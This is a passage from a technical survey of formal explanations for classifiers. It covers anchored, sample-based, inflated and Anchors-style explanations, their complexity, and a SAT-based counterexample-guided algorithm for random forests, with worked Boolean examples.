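Adding not-d to {a, not-c} excludes 1001, but also excludes the supporting reference 1101. The new label therefore makes the best explanation one literal longer and lowers its anchoring level from 2 to 1.

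If a subset-minimal explanation covers m opposing references, none of which is x itself, adding at most m literals is enough to exclude them all. Each reference differs from x in at least one condition, so adding the literal of x for that condition excludes it. Fewer literals are often enough, because one literal can exclude several references. The resulting explanation is 0-anchored, but the added literals may exclude supporting references too. Reaching the highest possible level may require a quite different explanation.

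### When the shortest explanation has less support

The proof does not cover minimum size. Anchoring can conflict with it even when the classifier is right about every reference. Take the function a or (b and c) from the previous section and add a fourth condition, d, which the function ignores. Let x = 1111, and let the references be 0110, 0111 and 1000, all labelled 1 and all classified as 1.

| Explanation | Literals | References covered | Rows covered, out of 16 |
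|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1 | 1000 | 8 |
| {b, c} | 2 | 0110, 0111 | 4 |

The minimum-size explanation is {a}, but {b, c} is the only most anchored one. No explanation can cover 1000 and either of the other two references, because it could contain only literals that the covered references all share with x, and there are none. As the proof requires, {b, c} is subset-minimal, and the references give a reason to prefer it even though it is longer.

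The most anchored explanation can be longer than the shortest one by as much as we like. Arenas and colleagues' family of decision trees includes one that gives class 1 when the first condition is true or the last 100 conditions are all true. For an instance in which every condition is true, the shortest explanation has one literal. Suppose the explainee knows two positive cases in which the first condition is false and the last 100 are true, and which differ in some condition the tree ignores, but only one in which the first condition is true and all the others are false. The most anchored explanation then has 100 literals, none of them redundant, and the classifier has made no mistake.

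The length that anchoring adds therefore depends partly on the level. In the smaller example, level 1 adds nothing because {a} is already 1-anchored, level 2 requires one more literal, and level 3 is impossible. In general, the shortest k-anchored explanation never gets shorter as k rises, since every explanation that meets a higher level also meets the lower ones.

### How much support to expect at a given length

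A simple model gives a baseline for how many references an explanation is likely to cover. Suppose that all conditions are independent and the explainee's N references come uniformly at random from all possible rows. A reference satisfies any one literal with probability 1/2, so it satisfies all the literals in an explanation of length s with probability 1/2^s. The expected number of references covered is then

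N / 2^s.

With 1,000 references, an explanation of three literals should cover 125 of them. An explanation of ten literals should cover about one, and has a 62% chance of covering any. If the classifier's predictions match every reference's label, all the references that an explanation covers support it.

Disagreements pull the other way. Suppose the classifier contradicts 5% of the labels, at random, and always by putting an opposing reference in the decided class. An explanation of length s should then cover 0.05N/2^s opposing references, and the chance that it covers none is (1 − 0.05/2^s)^N. For N = 1,000:

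| Literals | References covered, on average | Opposing ones among them, on average | Chance of covering no opposing reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 6.3 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 31 | 1.6 | 21% |
| 7 | 7.8 | 0.39 | 68% |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 95% |

A short explanation covers many references, almost certainly including one that disqualifies it, while a long explanation probably avoids disqualifying references but has little support. This assumes the explanation is chosen without looking at the references. A method that searches thousands of explanations can often find a better one, especially if the classifier's mistakes are concentrated in one part of the feature space.

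In real data, coverage can shrink more slowly or more quickly than in this baseline. Thresholds on the same attribute depend on one another, and different attributes can be correlated, so a reference that satisfies nine literals of an explanation will often satisfy the tenth. But a literal that is true of only 1% of people reduces coverage a hundredfold instead of by half. The explainee's references are also unlikely to be a random sample. A loan officer mostly knows the kind of applicants her own branch attracts, so she may know dozens of cases like x or none.

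Audemard and colleagues' australian dataset shows how large the departure can be. It has 690 instances, and their random forests for it use an average of 1,564 conditions. With a fifth of the instances as references, or about 138, the best explanations found covered 16.6 supporting references on average. In the uniform model, an explanation of three literals would cover roughly that many. Audemard and colleagues don't report the lengths of their explanations, but Takemura and colleagues found on Adult that explanations of forests can run to dozens of literals. The true maximum average coverage may be higher than 16.6, since 86 of the 100 searches timed out before ruling out a better explanation.

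Average coverage can also hide large differences between explanations. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) counts how many real images each explanation covers. A few explanations covered many images, while a large number covered only a few. The study used four groups of images, each defined by a model's behavior. For every group, at least one of the methods tested found five or fewer explanations, out of thousands, that together covered all the images. A search for the most anchored explanation looks for one of these rare, broad explanations, so average coverage is a poor guide to what it will find.

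### When no anchored explanation exists

The full description of an instance x is always a plain abductive explanation, and Audemard and colleagues argue that it is always 0-anchored too. It covers only x, so it seems unable to cover an opposing reference. From this they conclude that every instance has a most anchored explanation.

The argument fails if x is itself a reference and its label contradicts the classifier. In the worked example, suppose the explainee is sure that 1000 belongs in class 0. Then x is an opposing reference, and every explanation of x covers it, including the full description, because an explanation has to be true of the instance it explains. So no explanation is anchored at any level, including 0, and there is no most anchored one.

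The problem is that the argument shows only that the full description covers no reference that *the classifier* puts in the other class, which is true of every abductive explanation. The definition instead forbids covering a reference that *the explainee* puts in the other class. Audemard and colleagues explicitly allow references that the classifier gets wrong, so their definitions don't exclude this case. They could repair the claim by requiring that x not be an opposing reference.

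The experiments were unlikely to encounter this problem because the references came from the training data and the instances to explain came from the test data. It could arise there only if a training case and a test case satisfied exactly the same conditions. It may be more common in practice. An applicant who contests a refusal is often sure that the bank should have accepted her, which makes her own case an opposing reference. A method that requires anchoring then can't give her any explanation. That seems right if the aim is to find a reason she would accept, because any reason that fits her case would, in her view, support a wrong decision. She may still want a plain abductive explanation, which would at least show her which facts fixed the decision.

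### Covering more of the feature space instead

One can also prefer explanations with wide coverage without asking the explainee for any cases. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) starts from an abductive explanation that gives an exact value for each feature. To produce an inflated explanation, it expands each value into a set of values, making the sets as large as it can while still guaranteeing the decision. If a set grows to include all of a feature's possible values, that feature drops out of the explanation. For a tree ensemble, only the thresholds in the trees matter, so widening a range amounts to dropping literals for the thresholds inside it.

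An instance can have several inflated explanations, because a wider range for one feature may require a narrower range for another. Suppose a system predicts a high risk of disease when a person's age in years and weight in kg add up to at least 145. Ages run from 20 to 80 and weights from 50 to 150 kg. For a patient who is 65 years old and weighs 85 kg, one inflated explanation is "aged 60 to 80 and weighing 85 to 150 kg", and another is "aged 65 to 80 and weighing 80 to 150 kg". Neither can be widened. The first covers 20/60 × 65/100, or about 22%, of the feature space, and the second covers 17.5%.

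Izza and colleagues look for the inflated explanation that covers the most, which they call the most general one. Its relation to other inflated explanations is like that of a minimum-size explanation to other subset-minimal ones. To find it, they combine two solvers:

1. The first solver proposes the largest combination of ranges that contains the instance and that no earlier counterexample has ruled out.
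2. The second solver looks for a counterexample within those ranges.
3. If it finds one, the first solver receives a new constraint that excludes the counterexample, and the search returns to step 1.
4. If there is none, the proposal is the most general explanation, because the first solver has already tried everything larger.

In experiments on tree ensembles, the most general inflated explanations sometimes covered much more of the feature space than ordinary inflated explanations. On the appendicitis dataset, average coverage rose from 5.3% to 18.4%, while average length fell from 5.2 features to 4.2. On ann-thyroid, average coverage rose from 2.6% to 8.9%, and average length stayed at 1.9 features. But finding a most general explanation for appendicitis took 97 seconds even with the fastest of three encodings, compared with 0.16 seconds for an ordinary inflated explanation.

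Izza and colleagues measure coverage by multiplying the shares of each feature's range that the explanation allows. This treats every combination of values as equally likely, including combinations that never occur. Their alternative uses the share of training cases within each range, but it still multiplies the shares for separate features. An explanation could therefore score well even if no training case satisfied all its ranges at once. Anchoring avoids this problem because it counts whole cases, though usually far fewer of them.

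General coverage also doesn't depend on labels. For a or (b and c), the most general explanation of 1111 is {a}, which covers half of all rows, including 1000. An explainee who is sure that 1000 belongs in class 0 has a good reason to reject {a}, but she can still accept {b, c}. Izza and colleagues write that the broadest explanation is the one "most likely to seem sensible", but in their experiments they measured coverage and computation, not people's judgments. A broader explanation is more likely to include a case that the explainee knows the classifier gets wrong.

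If the classifier agrees with every label and the references are a uniform random sample, the two criteria converge as the sample grows. Out of 1,000 such references, {a} should cover about 500 and {b, c} about 250, so the broadest explanation would almost certainly be the most anchored too. With only the three references 0110, 0111 and 1000, {b, c} covered two and {a} covered one. Two more positive references in which a is true and b is false would have reversed that result.

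## What happens when an explanation is checked only against known instances?

An anchored explanation uses known instances to supplement a proof, but the proof takes a lot of computation and may be infeasible for a large neural network. A method that needs less computation skips the proof and checks only a finite list of instances with known classes, such as training data or cases on which someone has already run the classifier. It produces a sample-based explanation, which is a set of literals that is true of the instance x and of no listed instance in another class.

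An anchored explanation covers no opposing reference, so it always passes this less computationally demanding check against the reference list. Many sets of literals also pass the check without a proof that they guarantee the classifier's decision.

### What skipping the proof gains

With n conditions and m listed instances, checking a set of literals takes about mn comparisons, however complicated the classifier is. Cooper and Amgoud note that the check also works when the classifier is a black box, because it needs only inputs and outputs. They find a subset-minimal explanation by greedy deletion, which takes time proportional to mn². Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, reduce this to mn:

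1. For each listed instance in another class, note the conditions on which it differs from x.
2. An explanation must include at least one condition from each of these sets, or it would cover that instance.
3. Go through the conditions one by one, and drop each unless it is the last one left in some set.

If the list consists of x = 1000 from the worked example and the seven references, each with the class the classifier gives it, only two instances are in class 0. The instance 0010 differs from x in a and c, and 0110 differs from it in a, b and c. Either a or not-c is enough to exclude both, so the subset-minimal sample-based explanations are {a} and {not-c}, each half as long as the shortest abductive explanation.

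The explanation {a} is wrong because it covers 1110 and 1111, which the classifier puts in class 0. Neither is a reference, so a check against the references alone can't detect the error. {a} looks excellent on that check because it covers three supporting references, one more than the most anchored explanation {a, not-c}, and no opposing one. {not-c} is also wrong, because it covers 0001 and 0101.

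Sample-based explanations tend to be short because they have fewer counterexamples to exclude. Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier prove in *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations* that every subset-minimal abductive explanation contains a sample-based one. A set of literals that is sufficient on all instances is also sufficient on the known ones, where some of its literals may be redundant. The shortest sample-based explanation is therefore never longer than the shortest abductive one.

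Marques-Silva and colleagues show that, even without the proof, finding a shortest sample-based explanation is NP-hard, and one instance can have exponentially many subset-minimal explanations. For example, if 20 listed instances each differ from x in a separate pair of conditions, an explanation must take one condition from each pair, so there are more than a million subset-minimal explanations.

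Marques-Silva and colleagues call sample-based abductive explanations optimistic because a new instance can refute them. Contrastive explanations don't have this weakness. If a listed instance differs from x only in a and c and is in the other class, then changing a and c reverses the decision, regardless of the unlisted instances.

### The Anchors method

The Anchors tool also relies on samples, but it generates them itself and tolerates some exceptions. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) use "anchor" to mean a rule that keeps the prediction the same with high probability, not a reference instance. Seldon's *Anchors*, the documentation of one software version, gives an example from census data. The model predicts that a person earns no more than 50,000 a year, and the anchor is that the person has never married and is recorded as the child of someone in the household.

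Two quantities describe an anchor A. *Coverage* is the share of the population that satisfies it. *Precision* is the probability that the classifier gives the same class as for x to a random instance that satisfies A. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of the method, writes it as an expected value:

prec(A) = E[1 if f(z) = f(x), otherwise 0], with z drawn from D(z | A, x).

D is a distribution of instances that the method can sample from, and it may depend on x. The method looks for the anchor with the largest coverage among those that satisfy

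P(prec(A) ≥ t) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here t is the required precision, 0.95 by default in Seldon's version, and δ is the accepted risk of error in estimating it. For example, if 59 independent draws all give the same class as x, we can reject a precision below 95% with a 5% risk of error, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. However, no number of random draws can prove that a rule has no exceptions.

Unlike greedy deletion, Anchors starts from an empty rule and adds literals. To estimate a rule's precision on tabular data, it keeps the values named in the rule, draws the others from training data and queries the classifier. At each step it keeps the most precise candidates, and it stops when at least one reaches the precision threshold. If the empty rule already reaches the threshold, Anchors returns it, which is how the method could produce so many empty explanations in Fernandes and Rocha's experiments.

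If all rows in the worked example are equally likely, {a} has a precision of 75%, because two of the eight rows it covers are in class 0. It fails the 95% threshold, while {a, not-c} passes with a precision of 100% and a coverage of 25%. The two exceptions to {a} are the rows in which b and c are also true. If those rows make up only 4% of the sampled instances that satisfy a, {a} has a precision of 96% and passes. Precision therefore depends on the sampling distribution as well as the classifier. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) accordingly describes anchors as heuristic approximations of sufficient reasons.

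### When two explanations contradict each other

In the worked example, the classifier puts 0110 in class 0, and {b, c} is a subset-minimal sample-based explanation of that decision. {a} is one for x, which is in class 1. Both explanations cover 1110, so if both were right, 1110 would be in both classes. Cooper and Amgoud give a more familiar example, in which a classifier classifies a mouse as a mammal because it gives milk and an eagle as not a mammal because it lays eggs. A platypus gives milk and lays eggs, so the two explanations would make it both a mammal and not a mammal.

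Three properties would be desirable in a method that explains every instance on a list:

- Success: every listed instance gets at least one explanation.
- Coherence: explanations for different classes never cover the same possible instance.
- Irreducibility: removing any literal from an explanation would make it cover a listed instance of another class.

Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier prove that a method that returns only subset-minimal sample-based explanations can't guarantee both success and coherence. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, extend this into a wider study of which properties are compatible. Any two of the three can hold together, but not all three. Their proof needs only three instances with two features:

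| Instance | First feature | Second feature | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The only irreducible explanation of x₁ is "the second feature is 1", because x₃ has the same first feature as x₁. Likewise, the only irreducible explanation of x₂ is "the first feature is 1". Success requires the method to return both explanations, but they both cover the unlisted instance (1, 1), which violates coherence.

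This proof uses three classes, but the conflict also arises for binary classifiers. Let the list contain 100 and 001 in class 1, and 000 and 011 in class 0. The instance 000 differs from 100 only in the first condition, so any explanation of 100 must include that condition. That condition alone is enough, because it is false in both class-0 instances. By the same reasoning, the only irreducible explanation of 011 is that the second condition is true. Both explanations cover 110 and 111.

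Proven abductive explanations avoid this problem. If two of them for different classes covered the same instance, the classifier would have to give that instance two classes. Subset-minimal abductive explanations therefore never contradict each other, and they always exist. The conflict arises only because the list of known instances is incomplete.

### Which property to give up

Ordinary sample-based explanations can be incoherent, because explanations for different classes can apply to the same possible instance. To see how often they conflict, Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier generated every possible instance for five datasets, some in shortened form, and computed explanations from random subsets of these instances. When the subsets contained half of all possible instances, between 0.04% and 3.5% of explanations were free of conflict. Even when they contained 94%, only 39% to 67% were.

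They treat these figures as the share of correct explanations, but the true share could be higher, because a conflict shows only that at least one of the two explanations is wrong. In the worked example, {b, c} is a correct abductive explanation, although it conflicts with the incorrect {a}. Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier add that real cases may occupy only a small part of the feature space, in which case the test would be too pessimistic.

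A method can instead give up success and leave some decisions unexplained. The most cautious version discards every explanation that conflicts with another, and in these experiments it left no explanation for any instance. A less drastic version forms groups of mutually compatible explanations, selects the groups that cover the most instances, and keeps only the explanations found in all the selected groups. The share of instances it explained ranged from 14% on Adult to 96% on a dataset about reoffending. A bank that owes every refused applicant an explanation could hardly use such a method.

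Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui prefer to give up irreducibility, partly because the law may entitle people to an explanation. They use a dataset of 101 zoo animals, described by 16 features and sorted into seven classes, to illustrate the problem. The shortest explanation for classing an antelope as a mammal is that it gives milk, and the shortest for classing a crow as a bird is that it has feathers. These explanations conflict because an animal could in principle have both features, though none in the dataset does.

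They consider two ways to restore coherence:

- *Irrefutable explanations* are compatible with every sample-based explanation for another class. The one they give for the antelope has 14 literals, including that it isn't venomous and has four legs, and none can be removed.
- *Surrogate explanations* come from a decision tree that agrees with the classifier on every listed instance. The antelope's explanation is still that it gives milk, but the crow's is now that it has feathers and gives no milk.

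The surrogate explanations are much shorter, but they are proved only for the tree, which may disagree with the classifier on unlisted animals. Irrefutable explanations can also be wrong about the classifier. Suppose the list contains only (0, 0), in class 0, and (0, 1), in class 1. Then "the second feature is 0" is an irrefutable explanation of the first instance, but the classifier may put (1, 0) in class 1.

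### Explanations that the sample can guarantee

Some sample-based explanations are certain to be correct, even without access to the classifier. Mencía, Béjar and colleagues, in *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus*, identify exactly which ones. Their example lists six of the eight possible rows of three Boolean features:

| Instance | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
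| I₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| I₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| I₄ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I₅ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| I₆ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For I₁, {x₁ = 0} is a sample-based explanation because every listed instance with x₁ = 0 is in class 0. But it also covers the unlisted row 010, which may be in class 1. The longer explanation {x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0} covers only I₁ and I₂, which are both listed and in class 0, so no further information about the classifier can refute it.

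The method builds such explanations with the *consensus* operation from propositional logic. It starts with the full descriptions of the listed instances in one class. For example, I₁ and I₂ are both in class 0, agree on x₁ and x₂, and between them cover both values of x₃, so the operation drops x₃. To drop a feature with more than two values, it needs an explanation for each value. Repeating the operation produces every explanation that covers only listed instances in the decided class.

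Mencía and colleagues prove that these are the only sample-based explanations guaranteed to be correct for every classifier that fits the list. If an explanation covers an unlisted row, some classifier agrees with the whole list and puts that row in another class. For the same reason, these are the only ones certain to remain valid as the list grows. They satisfy success, because the full description of a listed instance always qualifies, and coherence, because they are all correct. They therefore cannot also satisfy irreducibility. For example, the second literal in {x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0} is redundant on the list but needed to exclude the unknown row.

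To test an explanation, one counts the listed instances of the decided class that it covers and compares that count with the number of possible rows it covers. An instance has at most as many of these explanations as there are listed instances, so the shortest can be found in polynomial time, whereas finding the shortest ordinary sample-based explanation is NP-hard.

### The price in length

With n Boolean features, an explanation of s literals covers 2^(n−s) rows. If the list contains m instances of the decided class, the explanation can't cover more than m rows, so

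2^(n−s) ≤ m, and therefore s ≥ n − log₂ m.

With 20 features and 1,000 instances of the class, an explanation needs at least 11 literals, since one with ten would cover 1,024 rows. Eleven are enough only if the instances happen to fill exactly the right part of the feature space. Lowering the bound by one literal requires twice as many instances, and an explanation of three literals would need at least 131,072. A domain theory can reduce these numbers, because impossible rows don't have to be among the instances.

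The worked example shows how the length depends on the evidence behind the explanation. For x = 1000, with x and the seven references on the list, the shortest explanations are:

| Requirement | Shortest explanations | Certain to be correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Covers no listed instance of class 0 | {a}, {not-c} | no |
| Sufficient by proof from the classifier | {a, not-b}, {a, not-c}, {not-c, not-d} | yes |
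| Covers only listed instances of class 1 | {a, not-b, not-d}, {a, not-c, not-d}, {not-b, not-c, not-d} | yes |

Mencía and colleagues measured the lengths on three datasets, treating each one as a record of a classifier's behavior:

| Dataset | Instances | Features | Explanations per instance | Average length of the shortest | Shortest overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zoo | 59 | 16 | 3.03 | 14.98 | 14 |
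| kr-vs-kp (chess) | 3,196 | 36 | 11.86 | 33.68 | 31 |
| car | 1,728 | 6 | 24.12 | 2.10 | 1 |

In the zoo dataset, 16 of the 59 animals had no explanation other than their full description. The chess dataset has only Boolean features, so the bound would allow 25 literals if all 3,196 instances were in one class. The shortest explanation had 31 literals because the instances are scattered across the feature space. The car dataset contains every possible combination of values, so its explanations are the same as those that a proof from the classifier would give. Computation took an average of about two seconds per instance on the chess data and less on the others.

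In a second experiment, Mencía and colleagues started with 5% of a dataset and added random instances until the list was complete. The explanations shortened gradually on two datasets of 64 instances each, but on car most of the reduction came near the end. They suggest that car's larger size may be the reason, and a rough calculation supports this. An explanation that fixes two of car's six features covers at least 108 instances, and a single missing instance removes the guarantee. Even with 90% of all instances on the list, the chance that all 108 are there is less than 1 in 50,000.

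They present these explanations as a complement to shorter ones, and acknowledge that the guarantee makes them longer. One proposed use is to check other sample-based explanations for missing literals. Someone who can query the classifier can test whether a Boolean feature is necessary with a single query, by flipping its value in x and seeing whether the class changes. Any sample-based explanation that omits a necessary feature is wrong. This test catches some errors, but it would not show that {a} is wrong in the worked example, where no feature is necessary.

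## How is an anchored explanation computed?

Adding a literal to an explanation can exclude counterexamples and opposing references, but it can also exclude supporting references. An explanation therefore needs enough literals to guarantee the decision and few enough to cover familiar cases. Greedy deletion ignores which supporting references each deletion would let in, so the anchoring level it reaches depends on the order of deletions. In the worked example, a version that also skips any deletion that would let in an opposing reference ends on {a, not-c} if it deletes not-b first, and on {a, not-b} if it deletes not-c first. The first explanation covers two supporting references, and the second covers only one.

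### Choosing references instead of literals

It is easier to see what an anchored explanation requires if we choose the references first and the literals afterwards. Suppose an explanation of x has to cover every reference in a group S. It can then contain only literals that x shares with all of them. Write shared(S) for the set of all such literals. Then:

A k-anchored explanation of x exists exactly when there is a group S of k supporting references for which shared(S) is sufficient for the decision and covers no opposing reference.

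The proof has two directions:

- If shared(S) meets both conditions, it is itself a k-anchored explanation, because it covers all k references in S.
- Conversely, take any k-anchored explanation t, and let S consist of k supporting references that t covers. Every literal in t is true of x and of all the references in S, so shared(S) contains t. Any further literals in shared(S) only narrow the coverage, so they can't let in a counterexample or an opposing reference.

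In the worked example, x is 1000 and the supporting references are 0011, 1010, 1100 and 1101. To find out whether x has a 2-anchored explanation, we need to look at only six pairs:

| References to cover | Literals that x shares with both | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| 1100, 1101 | a, not-c | yes |
| 1010, 1100 | a, not-d | no, covers 1110 |
| 1010, 1101 | a | no, covers 1110 |
| 0011, 1010 | not-b | no, covers 0001 |
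| 0011, 1100 | none | no, covers everything |
| 0011, 1101 | none | no, covers everything |

The set {a, not-c} also covers no opposing reference, so level 2 is possible. Level 3 is impossible because x shares at most the literal a with any group of three.

Trying every group is practical if k is small. With 100 supporting references, level 1 has 100 groups, level 2 has 4,950 and level 3 has 161,700, and each group takes at most one sufficiency check. For any fixed k, the number of checks grows polynomially with the number of references. But level 10 has about 17 trillion groups, so finding the most anchored explanation requires a better method.

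### How hard the problem is

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, "Does this logical formula have a solution?" is in NP, because any solution proves the answer is yes. A problem is in coNP if every "no" has such a proof. "Is this set of literals sufficient?" is in coNP, because a counterexample proves that it isn't.

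"Does x have a k-anchored explanation?" combines both kinds of problem. Someone who claims that the answer is yes can name a group S, but to check the claim we still have to show that shared(S) has no counterexample. Leaving aside the opposing references, which take little time to check, the problem has the form:

*There is* a group S of k supporting references such that, *for every* feasible instance x′ that shared(S) covers, f(x′) = f(x).

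Problems of this form belong to Σ₂ᵖ, a class at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above NP and coNP. Audemard and colleagues prove that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when k is above 0 and is part of the input, even if the classifier is a random forest. This means it is as hard as any problem in Σ₂ᵖ. An efficient translation of the problem into a single formula for a logic solver would imply that NP and coNP are the same, which most researchers doubt.

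If k is fixed in advance, the problem is only in coNP, because there are polynomially many groups. A short proof that no k-anchored explanation exists can list, for each group, either a counterexample or an opposing reference that the group's shared literals cover.

Recognizing a subset-minimal explanation is also easier than deciding whether an anchored one exists. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, prove that deciding whether a set of literals is a subset-minimal explanation of a random forest is DP-complete. DP problems combine one NP condition with one coNP condition. Here the coNP condition is that the set is sufficient, and the NP condition is that each literal is necessary, which a counterexample for each literal proves.

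For decision trees, the sufficiency check takes polynomial time, so a computer can quickly verify a suitable group S. The problem is therefore in NP, and Audemard and colleagues report that it is NP-complete.

A small construction shows why the problem is still hard when sufficiency is easy to check. Suppose a host wants to invite k guests from a list, no two of whom have quarreled. This is a known NP-complete problem, and we can translate it into a search for an anchored explanation:

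1. Create two conditions for each quarrel, one for each of the two people involved, and one further condition for each person on the list.
2. For each quarrel, add an opposing reference that differs from x in exactly the two conditions for that quarrel.
3. For each person, add a supporting reference that differs from x in the person's own condition and in his or her condition for each quarrel.

An explanation that covers only one party to a quarrel can't use that party's literal, but it can use the other party's literal to exclude the opposing reference. An explanation that covers both parties can use neither literal, so it also covers the opposing reference. A k-anchored explanation therefore exists exactly when the host can find k suitable guests. The construction works even if the classifier puts every instance in the same class. Every set of literals is then sufficient, so the only difficulty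 is to cover enough supporting references without covering an opposing one.

### The search for a candidate and a counterexample

Audemard and colleagues split the problem into two searches, both using a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist. One search finds a candidate set of literals that fits the references, and the other looks for an instance that shows the set is insufficient. The approach adapts counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a technique for verifying hardware and software.

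The formula for the first search has two kinds of variables. Each literal ℓ of x has a selector variable s(ℓ), which is true if the candidate contains ℓ. Each supporting reference r has a coverage variable p(r), which can be true only if the candidate covers r. Three groups of clauses connect them:

- *Coverage:* for each supporting reference r and each literal ℓ of x that is false in r, "not s(ℓ) or not p(r)". The candidate can't contain a literal that excludes r and also count r as covered.
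- *Support:* at least k of the coverage variables are true.
- *No opposition:* for each opposing reference, s(ℓ) is true for at least one literal ℓ of x that is false in that reference.

The algorithm starts with k = 1 and proceeds as follows:

1. Search for a solution to the formula. If there is none, no k-anchored explanation exists. Stop and return the last explanation found, if any.
2. Otherwise, let the candidate t consist of the literals whose selector variables are true in the solution.
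3. Search for a counterexample, which is a feasible instance that t covers and the classifier puts in the other class.
4. If there is one, add a clause that requires at least one literal of x outside t, and return to step 1.
5. If there is none, t is a k-anchored explanation. Delete its redundant literals, count the supporting references that the result covers, set k to one more than that number, and return to step 1.

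The clause in step 4 blocks t and all its subsets, which is correct because every subset of t covers the same counterexample. Blocking only the exact solution that failed would require a much longer clause and eliminate one solution at a time. An explainee who has chosen a level in advance can stop the search as soon as an explanation reaches it.

If the search runs out of time after finding an explanation, that explanation is still proven and its anchoring level is known, but a higher level may be possible. Such timeouts were common in Audemard and colleagues' experiments on 14 datasets, mostly with forests that used more than a thousand conditions.

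### Translating a forest into logic

For step 3, the SAT solver needs a formula that is true exactly when the forest gives the other class. *PyXAI* (Audemard, Marquis and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation that gives each tree a variable y. If y is true, the formula forbids every path in the tree that leads to the decided class, so the tree must vote for the other class. Another constraint requires more than half of the y variables to be true. If the formula has no solution in which all the literals of t hold, t is sufficient.

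The three trees in the earlier forest vote for class 1 when a is true, when b is true and when b is false, respectively. A counterexample to {a} would need the last two trees to both vote for class 0. This would require b to be both false and true, so the formula has no solution and {a} is sufficient.

The formula in step 3 also includes the domain theory, so that the solver can't return an impossible instance as a counterexample.

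### A run on the worked example

The coverage clauses for x = 1000 follow from comparing x with each supporting reference:

| Supporting reference | Literals that exclude it |
|---|---|
| 0011 | a, not-c, not-d |
| 1010 | not-c |
| 1100 | not-b |
| 1101 | not-b, not-d |

The opposing reference 0000 differs from x only in a, so every candidate must contain a. Including a also excludes the other two opposing references, 0010 and 0110, in which a is false. Since a also excludes 0011, no candidate can cover that supporting reference. The solver can derive all of this before it uses the classifier.

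Audemard and colleagues describe a run that begins at k = 1 with the candidate {a}. This set fits the references very well, but the search for a counterexample finds 1110. The algorithm adds the clause "not-b, not-c or not-d", so the next candidate must contain at least one of these literals.

The next candidate in the run is {a, not-c}, which has no counterexample and no redundant literal. The algorithm required only one supporting reference at this step, but this explanation covers two, 1100 and 1101, so it is already 2-anchored. The search can therefore skip to k = 3.

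At k = 3, the candidate would have to cover 1010, 1100 and 1101, since it cannot cover 0011. These three references exclude not-b, not-c and not-d, which leaves only {a}. But the clause that blocked {a} requires one of the excluded literals, and it still applies because {a} is insufficient whatever k is. The formula therefore has no solution, which proves that {a, not-c} is most anchored.

### Deleting redundant literals

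A candidate can also be longer than necessary. In another run, Audemard and colleagues start from {a, not-c, not-d}, which covers only one supporting reference, 1100. Greedy deletion then tries each literal in turn:

1. Without a, the set is {not-c, not-d}. It is sufficient but covers the opposing reference 0000, so the algorithm keeps a.
2. Without not-c, the set is {a, not-d}. It covers the counterexample 1110, so the algorithm keeps not-c.
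3. Without not-d, the set is {a, not-c}. It is sufficient and covers no opposing reference, so the algorithm deletes not-d.

This deletion also makes the explanation cover the supporting reference 1101 and raises the level from 1 to 2. The search can again continue with k = 3. Shortening an explanation between levels saves time because each skipped level could have required many candidates and sufficiency checks. Audemard and colleagues note that a user who doesn't need a minimal explanation can leave out the last round of deletions, but the earlier rounds usually speed up the search.

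Greedy deletion preserves both anchoring conditions, but the algorithm only has to check one of them. A deletion never loses a supporting reference, but it might let in an opposing one, so the algorithm checks for opposing references each time.

One pass through the literals is still enough, because later deletions can exclude neither a counterexample nor an opposing reference. The result is a subset-minimal anchored explanation.

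### Ways to reduce the number of candidates

When a short candidate fails, it rules out few others. After {a} fails, the clause "not-b, not-c or not-d" still permits {a, not-d}, which the same counterexample refutes. If the algorithm had tried {a, not-d} first, the new clause would have been "not-b or not-c", which also rules out {a}.

Audemard and colleagues therefore propose looking for candidates with as many literals as possible. A MaxSAT solver could guarantee finding the largest candidate. A local search, which improves a candidate through small changes, would be faster but might miss the largest one. Longer candidates are also more likely to be sufficient. At k = 1 in the worked example, the largest candidates are {a, not-b, not-d} and {a, not-c, not-d}, and both are sufficient. Each covers only one supporting reference, but shortening them by greedy deletion can raise that number.

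The result about shared literals suggests another way to lengthen candidates without an optimization step. When the solver returns a solution, the algorithm can take any k of the references marked as covered and replace the candidate with all the literals that x shares with them. If that set is insufficient, no explanation can cover all k references, and the blocking clause rules out the whole group. The search then tests at most one candidate per group at each level, instead of possibly testing many subsets of the same shared literals.

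A counterexample can also yield a stronger clause than the failed candidate does. The counterexample 1110 differs from x only in b and c, so every explanation of x must contain not-b or not-c. If the algorithm adds this clause as soon as {a} fails, it rules out {a, not-d} too. The algorithm then treats the counterexample as another opposing reference. Izza and colleagues exclude counterexamples in a similar way when they search for the most general explanation.

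### Other classifiers

Audemard and colleagues tested the algorithm only on random forests and list other classifiers as future work. The clauses about the references use only x and the references, so adapting the algorithm to another classifier means replacing the search for a counterexample. For decision trees, and for linear models with independent features, the fast sufficiency checks described earlier can take its place.

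Checking sufficiency for boosted trees is coNP-complete, according to the documentation of PyXAI, the software library that Takemura and colleagues used as a comparison. Finding an anchored explanation is at least as hard for boosted trees as for random forests, because boosted trees can reproduce a forest's majority vote if every leaf scores +1 or −1.

### Available software

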